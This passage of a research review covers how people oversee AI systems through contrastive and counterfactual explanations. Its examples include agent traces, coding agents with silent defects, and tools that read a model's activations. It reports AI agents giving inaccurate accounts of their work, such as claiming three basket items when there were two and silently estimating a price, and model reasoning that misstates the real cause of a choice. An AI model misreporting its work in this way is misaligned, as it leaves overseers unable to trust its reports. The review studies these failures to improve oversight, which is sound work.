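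Software should therefore not assume that the officer's foil is the outcome that was most likely beforehand. The bank may approve most applicants, but an officer who has seen the refusal and glanced at Ana's debt may find referral a more natural alternative than approval.

The experiment had no real questioner, so it shows what people assume but not whether they are right. Participants also chose from three ready-made options. The researchers told them to assume that the questioner knew the same facts as they did, but an overseer often knows things that the software doesn't, such as what an applicant said on the phone.

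Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same 15 stories and compared each model's most frequent choice of foil with people's. The choices matched in 12 stories for Llama-3.1-70B, ten for GPT-5.2, six for Mistral-7B and five for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would match in about five. Newer models may do better, but for now Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

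With the loan model, that would take the officer one click, because there are only two other outcomes to choose from. It is harder when the output is open-ended. Someone surprised by a paragraph that a language model wrote may not be able to say what they had expected to read.

### Answering "why X instead of F?"

Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) shows how a program can use a stated foil to shorten its answer. Programmers write the goals of a BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent as a tree. Each goal branches into steps or into alternative ways of achieving it, and the branches end in actions.

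In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from a machine in Ann's office if she is in, or pay for good coffee at a shop. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six factors:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
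- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the only two factors left are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use that card.

To get from six to two, the program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the actual action and the foil separate. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because they apply equally to both actions. This is the idea behind Lipton's Difference Condition. The program also drops whatever made earlier actions possible, on the assumption that someone who asks about this action was not surprised by the ones before it.

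If the person doesn't name a foil, the program lists the actions the agent could have started instead and works out the answer for each. It then includes every factor that appears in any of those answers. Likewise, an officer who doesn't say what they expected would get both of Ana's debt thresholds, the one for a referral and the one for an approval.

Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same length, however long the full one was. That would be useful for a large system, whose full explanations might be too long for anyone to read.

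The results with people were less clear. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group read full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. But they did not rate their explanations as better, or as closer to the right level of detail.

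All three groups later compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

A badly chosen foil probably explains why people sometimes preferred the full version. In one situation, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." That explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake, but it leaves out that the first side was ready. Winikoff suspects that tossing had not occurred to most participants.

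The drone's explanation had a similar fault. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but flew towards a charging station. The software took "charging the battery" as the foil, so it explained that the drone was not yet at the station and left out the low battery, which anyone wondering why the drone was not guiding the rescuer needed to know about.

People who read no explanation trusted the systems about as much as the other groups did. In the same two situations, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly than readers of the full explanations were. Winikoff speculates that a long or complicated explanation can lower confidence. However, more trust is not necessarily good for oversight. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive answers would help anyone notice a mistake.

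### Predicting the answer a person would give

Buçinca and colleagues guess the foil by predicting what a person would have decided without help. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for an invented character, given the character's age, fitness, goals and preferences. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities.

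The software gives each exercise a score for each character,

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where gᵢ measures how well the exercise suits the character in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and wᵢ is the weight given to that respect. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the choices of an exercise scientist and another to the choices of laypeople working alone. The method then has four steps:

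1. *Find the AI's choice.* This is normally the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights. For Natalie it is pilates.
2. *Predict the person's choice.* This is the exercise with the highest score under the laypeople's weights, leaving out the one the AI chose. For Natalie it is resistance training, which becomes the foil.
3. *Compare them.* For each respect, the software calculates wᵢ × [gᵢ(AI's choice) − gᵢ(foil)] with the expert's weights. A positive result favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the foil. If the result is zero, the explanation leaves that respect out.
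4. *Write it up.* A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into text and adds any everyday knowledge the reader needs, such as that cardio exercise helps people lose weight.

Natalie's explanation presents resistance training as the choice many people would make, one that may build more muscle but does less for flexibility than pilates. An ordinary explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the option of doing it indoors in a group.

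This explanation contrasts two outcomes using a set of directional claims, and the foil determines which claims to include. The explanation is not a counterfactual contrast, because it doesn't specify how Natalie would have to be different for the AI to recommend resistance training.

The researchers tested the method on 628 people recruited online. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. In one group, the foil was a random exercise instead of a predicted one. In another, people answered first, and the software used their answer as the foil. The table shows how often people followed the AI's wrong recommendations, and how well they did on the last five questions, adjusted for their performance on the first five.

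| Help received | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted answer learned significantly more than people who saw unilateral explanations. Their decisions during the 14 questions were about as accurate, at 56% correct against 58% with unilateral explanations. For an overseer, the benefit would come later, because someone who has become better at the task is better placed to recognise a wrong answer.

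It is less certain how much the quality of the guess matters. People learned more with the predicted foil than with the random one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list was often a reasonable choice. In medicine, a random treatment would usually be absurd.

Using a person's own answer as the foil did not lead to more learning than using a predicted one, even though a person's own answer should be the perfect foil. One reason may be that people who had already picked the AI's choice got a unilateral explanation, since there was nothing to contrast. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free in their decisions than people who saw the contrast before deciding. Asking officers what they expected may therefore make them feel less competent and less free if the software then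 tells them they were wrong.

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than 20% of answers right, but only from the groups with AI support, which could make those groups look better. They also tested learning just after the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

None of the explanations reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with its support chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it on the same questions. The experiment's design may be partly responsible. To make the AI's mistakes plausible, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and used the next most likely wrong one as the foil. Participants were therefore given an explanation of why one wrong answer was better than another.

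The same could happen to a loan officer. If the model refused an applicant it should have approved, an explanation of why it refused her rather than referring her could be accurate and persuasive but still not lead the officer to consider approval.

### Arguments for and against

If a question has only two possible answers, a contrast between them always includes the right one. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that used such questions with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. In it, 80 people each judged whether 20 claims based on Wikipedia were true or false. One group saw the AI's verdict with a paragraph defending it. A second saw two paragraphs, in which the AI argued first that the claim was true and then that it was false. A third saw only the claim, and a fourth read relevant Wikipedia passages. A fifth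 group got both the passages and the AI's explanation, but did not do significantly better than people who read the passages alone.

The table divides the claims by whether the AI's single verdict was right.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
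| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Showing both sides greatly reduced overreliance, but people also answered correctly less often when the AI was right. The AI's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims, so the figures for showing both sides imply about 69% accuracy overall, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for the one-sided explanation. If the other figures in the table stayed the same, showing both sides would lead to more correct answers only when the AI was right less than 60% of the time. An overseer might still accept the lower accuracy if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

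Part of the improvement may have come from hiding the model's verdict, because people who saw both sides had no recommendation to follow. They most often decided by judging which argument was more convincing. In about a quarter of the analysed responses, people noticed that both paragraphs supported the same answer, because the model had failed to argue the other side. A newer model would probably argue the wrong side better, so people would lose that clue.

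People did about as well with the Wikipedia passages as with the two arguments when the AI's verdict was wrong, and at least as well when it was right. But reading the passages took them two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the AI's one-sided explanation.

### Comparing an agent's work with the request

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by visiting websites or writing and running code. People who delegate a task to an agent usually don't know what the right result is, so they have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. But they know what they asked for, and can check whether the agent did that or only something similar.

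In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used three studies led from Microsoft to examine how people do this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some familiarity with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It produces a *trace*, a record of its work that includes its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

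In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The results were wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list all of a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but the basket held two. The information needed to catch such errors was often available, but participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many checked only the final result.

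Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots. The *specification* display listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements of the request, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished results were correct and could still consult the full trace.

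| Display | Wrong results caught | All judgments correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 20 of 35 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 22 of 35 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 27 of 35 | 525 seconds |

The flowchart did worst, and participants' comments suggest why. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart is good at showing whether the agent's approach was sensible, but an agent can take a sensible approach and still misread a price.

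The specification display puts the request next to the result, which may be why people caught more errors with it. It was also the slowest, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. The ranking is tentative because the flowchart and the specification were only six wrong results apart. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions. For the aquarium, the agent had assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. From this, an overseer learns that another choice was possible, but not how much it would have mattered. "If you live in Washington, you would save this much instead" would be a full counterfactual contrast and would let the overseer see whether the assumption was worth checking.

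For the last study, the researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. A tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a question mark meant it had not found the information, and a cross meant it had found something that contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong.

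The table reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

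People caught errors faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more of them. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting correct results that people using the ordinary trace had rejected. Across all judgments, the new interface also saved less time, about 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

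The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, because a confident overseer has less reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused it. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. In that case, the participant was comparing the request with the agent's claims about the result rather than with the result itself.

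With 12 people, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The interval for the time taken to catch errors includes zero, and the one for confidence (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes it. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

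### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can compare code with a request more quickly by running tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

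*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows what that shortcut can miss. In the study, 36 people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two. In the remaining two, the code had a *silent defect*, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could reread the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

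One task was to work out what each member of a club owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero and the code would give 50. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

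Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had results. The table shows what happened in every case.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a requirement, but not in a way that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
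| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants produced evidence that could have exposed a silent defect in 35 of the 71 cases, and fixed the defect in 26 of those. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant had no such evidence. The paper's conclusion that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced this evidence therefore describes most of the failures, but not the study as a whole.

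Nearly all participants checked something, but the successful ones usually had in mind a specific way the code might depart from the request and chose a test that would show whether it did. One noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, as the instructions required, and found the defect by testing this.

A list of requirements is therefore not enough, since these participants had one throughout and still needed to know which requirements the passing checks had left untested. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point these out, but they did not test the idea. For the club's accounts, a tick beside "handles refunds" would be much less useful than a line showing that a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 gave 50 instead of the zero specified in the instructions. An overseer could verify that line without trusting the agent's description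 of its work.

As in the aquarium study, participants' confidence was a poor warning sign. They rated it four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where a defect remained. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

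Participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They recognised defects more often but were no more likely to do extra checks. An obvious failure may also have made them more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the real drop could easily be much smaller.

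The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 75% of cases, but fixed one that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable in only 8%. Real projects are much larger than these tasks, and their defects are not planted.

Skill at the task seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern supports Buçinca and colleagues' interest in explanations that teach. An overseer who understands the work can think of possible errors that the display doesn't list.

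## Predicting a language model from its explanation

An overseer has to predict what an AI will do next as well as check its finished work, and researchers now grade language models' explanations by how much they improve such predictions. Most of these tests use another language model as the predictor, which lets researchers test thousands of explanations, but a person might gain more or less from them than a model does.

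### The test and its score

The newer tests measure counterfactual simulatability in much the same way as Hase and Bansal's experiment with students. A predictor that has seen a model's answer to one question predicts its answer to a changed version, first without the model's explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanation's score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

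Suppose a loan officer has seen the model refuse Ana and must predict its decision on an applicant who has the same income and number of accounts but owes 12,000. The explanation "Her debt lowered her score" suggests only that this applicant will score higher than Ana. "With a debt of 12,500 or less, the model would have referred her" lets the officer predict a referral. But it would not help with an applicant who owes 15,000 and has one account, so how well an explanation does in such a test depends on which changes to Ana's case the researchers choose.

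It also depends on how well the predictor does unaided, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced a measure that allows for this:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanations produce. A rise from 70% to 80% is a normalized gain of a third, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of a half. A negative value means that the explanations made predictions worse.

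### What a model's own explanation adds

Harry Mayne also led the 2025 study in which models usually failed to find the smallest change that would reverse their answers, but the 2026 results are more favourable. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments and explain them, for example on whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Five language models acted as predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions. For most tasks, the second question in a pair described another case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features.

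Explanations helped for all 18 models. The table shows four of them, with accuracy averaged over the predictors.

| Model explained | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |

These four include the lowest and highest normalized gains in the study. The raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

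Part of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could therefore improve predictions by making the original answer seem unlikely to change, without showing what would change it.

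Much of the benefit also remained when another model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. Most of the gain therefore came from information that another competent model could supply, such as how age usually affects the risk of heart disease. The researchers take the drop as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, and they may be right.

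Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and said it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both cases, so it could not explain why the model treated them differently.

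Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Their definition does not require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

The gains also shrank as the changed case differed more from the original, and stronger predictors gained less. The two strongest gained about five points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. By the published averages, the two strongest also achieved a smaller share of their possible improvement, about 23% compared with about a third for the others.

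### What people gained

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave the same kind of test to people. Its 28 volunteers, all university students, read a general-knowledge question and the answer given by a "robot", which was GPT-4. They then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and later with it. All the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the participants had to guess even when they had no idea.

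Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers in 700, which could well be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

People did worst when the follow-up changed an assumption, for example by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if sea level were 4,000 metres higher. They were right on 36% of such questions without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped so little here because they could discuss the original conditions at length without covering the one that the follow-up changed. Explanations helped more when they stated a criterion that participants could apply to the new question.

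An explanation could also lead a participant to replace a good guess with a bad one. One participant wrote that the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison was plausible but did not determine the model's answer.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges to make the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 30 points on average, and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, so explanations could raise accuracy just by making the judges guess more often. This makes it hard to compare these gains with the much smaller human one. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while the share of questions it guessed on rose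 from 57% to 91%. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

### Words, sentences and reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several forms of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method identified the word or sentence in the passage that had most influenced each answer, and a template turned this into an explanation such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." The models also wrote their own explanations, either reasoning step by step before answering or justifying the answer afterward.

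The judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exact matches across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
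| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming a word added almost nothing. When a model has just answered "Arthur Woolf", the word "Arthur" unsurprisingly mattered, and it reveals nothing about the next answer. Naming the sentence helped much more, which seems to favour explanations that point to larger units of text.

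However, sentences may have done better simply because the judge never saw the passage, so a quoted sentence could give it the answer to the next question. For example, the sentence about Woolf mentions both the engine he patented in 1805 and an invention of 1804. The rewritten version kept the patent but dropped the invention, and such losses may be why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit.

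This can't be the whole explanation, because quoting random sentences to the judge raised its accuracy on Llama by only 4.5 points. But when Hong and Roth used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead, quoting the most important sentence raised that accuracy by only 3.9 points.

Step-by-step reasoning held up better, with a gain of 17.9 points under DeepSeek-R1. But it too revealed the contents of the passage. In one case, the judge read in the reasoning that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the Eastern one. Llama's reasoning also improved the judge's predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so roughly three quarters of its value was not specific to Llama.

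Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users helped predictors more than the reasoning the models had written first. That reasoning averaged 722 words, while the explanations averaged 135. In Hong and Roth's study, the reasoning averaged only about 33 words. Predictors may have trouble finding the relevant part of long reasoning.

### Finding causes by editing the prompt

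In both of these studies, the researchers had chosen the tasks in advance. An overseer more often has to explain something odd that nobody planned. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such behaviour and test its causes. It has four stages:

1. *Sample.* The system sends a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
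2. *Screen.* A second model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* An AI agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new responses each time. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

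One investigation began with a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses.

When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause.

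| Edit | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|
| None (names are "max" and "min") | 87% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs do | 73% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max", as "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", as "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The agent concluded that Gemma made errors because the names suggested an upper and a lower limit. This explanation is about as specific as it should be, since "upper" and "lower" also produced many errors and the rest of the script made no difference. Changing either name removed most of the errors, so an explanation that mentioned only "max" would be incomplete.

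Karvonen and colleagues base their test only on the measured results, not the agent's written conclusions, because some of those conclusions probably miss a cause or get one wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They discard claims that fall in between, so random variation should rarely produce a wrong label.

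Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" gives a true claim, while removing the rest of the script gives a false one. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because each was an idea the agent had thought worth testing.

### Factors without a relation

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. An *activation oracle* answers questions about the activations in ordinary language. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes them in words. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks them into labeled features.

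The predictor read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could consult one of the tools up to five times, but it could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

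| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B.

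To find out why, the researchers examined what the predictor had read from the natural-language autoencoder for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But only three of the 479 claims (0.6%) had any description, among those the predictor read, stating that one caused the other. Only 0.02% of the individual descriptions stated this.

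In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The researchers confirmed this by changing the setting. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor had been closer to the truth before it read the descriptions, but afterwards it concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the default did not matter.

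This is the same weakness as in "Ana's debt was a factor". A predictor can usually find the candidate factors by reading the conversation, but needs to know which of them would change the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about four published cases in which the autoencoder had helped identify a cause. They gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the right cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For behaviour like this, naming a possible cause seems easier than telling whether it is the real one.

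A missing relation may even have misled the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8. After reading the autoencoder's descriptions, it more often concluded that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The experiment does not prove that the missing relation caused the tools' failure, because the descriptions were also noisy and often repeated what was already in the conversation. The researchers also did not test a version that stated the correct relations, which would have come close to giving the predictor the answer.

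The same kinds of tools also helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual habit. A concept that appeared in the activations but not in the conversation could reveal what the model was hiding. The concept's name alone was enough, just as it is when a lender's list of factors includes religion.

### Training models to predict themselves

Since CHIVE produces thousands of claims with known answers, Karvonen and colleagues also used them as training data. They showed a model one of its own past conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to give the measured answer. They used about 37,000 such questions to train Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

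Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they had not trained on. They also improved on conversations from a different source, in which an AI auditor had tried to provoke risky behaviour. In both settings, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation.

They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of this training. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, which gained 35 points on hints but only two on more general questions. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" when asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. An ideal model would answer "yes" in 100% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 0% of the others.

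| Model and hint | "Yes" when the hint had mattered, before → after training | "Yes" when it had not, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, quiz hints | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, quiz hints | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

The smaller model at first answered "yes" to nearly everything. Training taught it to distinguish hints that had changed its answer from hints that hadn't, at least when the hint was a user's opinion. The larger model became more accurate but still missed most of the hints that had changed its answer, so an overseer who trusted its "no" would often be wrong.

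The models do not seem to have learned this through introspection. A different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, so the evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations were more specific than a "yes" or "no" because they named causes and described the edits that would test them. They helped weak predictors but made predictions worse for those that could already read the conversation well, because the counterfactuals were confident, detailed and often wrong.

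Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which would leave its explanations out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state whether removing a cue would change their answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. They took the correct answers from the model as it was before training, and penalised the model during training for drifting from its original behaviour.

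The model's behaviour still drifted a little, but its explanations changed with it. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on quiz questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments about stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. If this holds more widely, developers may not have to collect new training data each time a model's behaviour shifts slightly.

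### Model predictors and reruns

Nearly all of these results come from models predicting other models. On the questions that Hong and Roth's volunteers answered, the judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models also don't tire when reading long conversations, as people do. The best evidence on people is still the two-point gain among 28 students, who were given explanations from a model that is now very old.

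Prediction may also be unnecessary because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. They asked a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering to choose two television shows from a list of 14. One of its picks was always *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. That one edit would show an overseer that the show's position affected the choice, which the model's reasoning didn't reveal.

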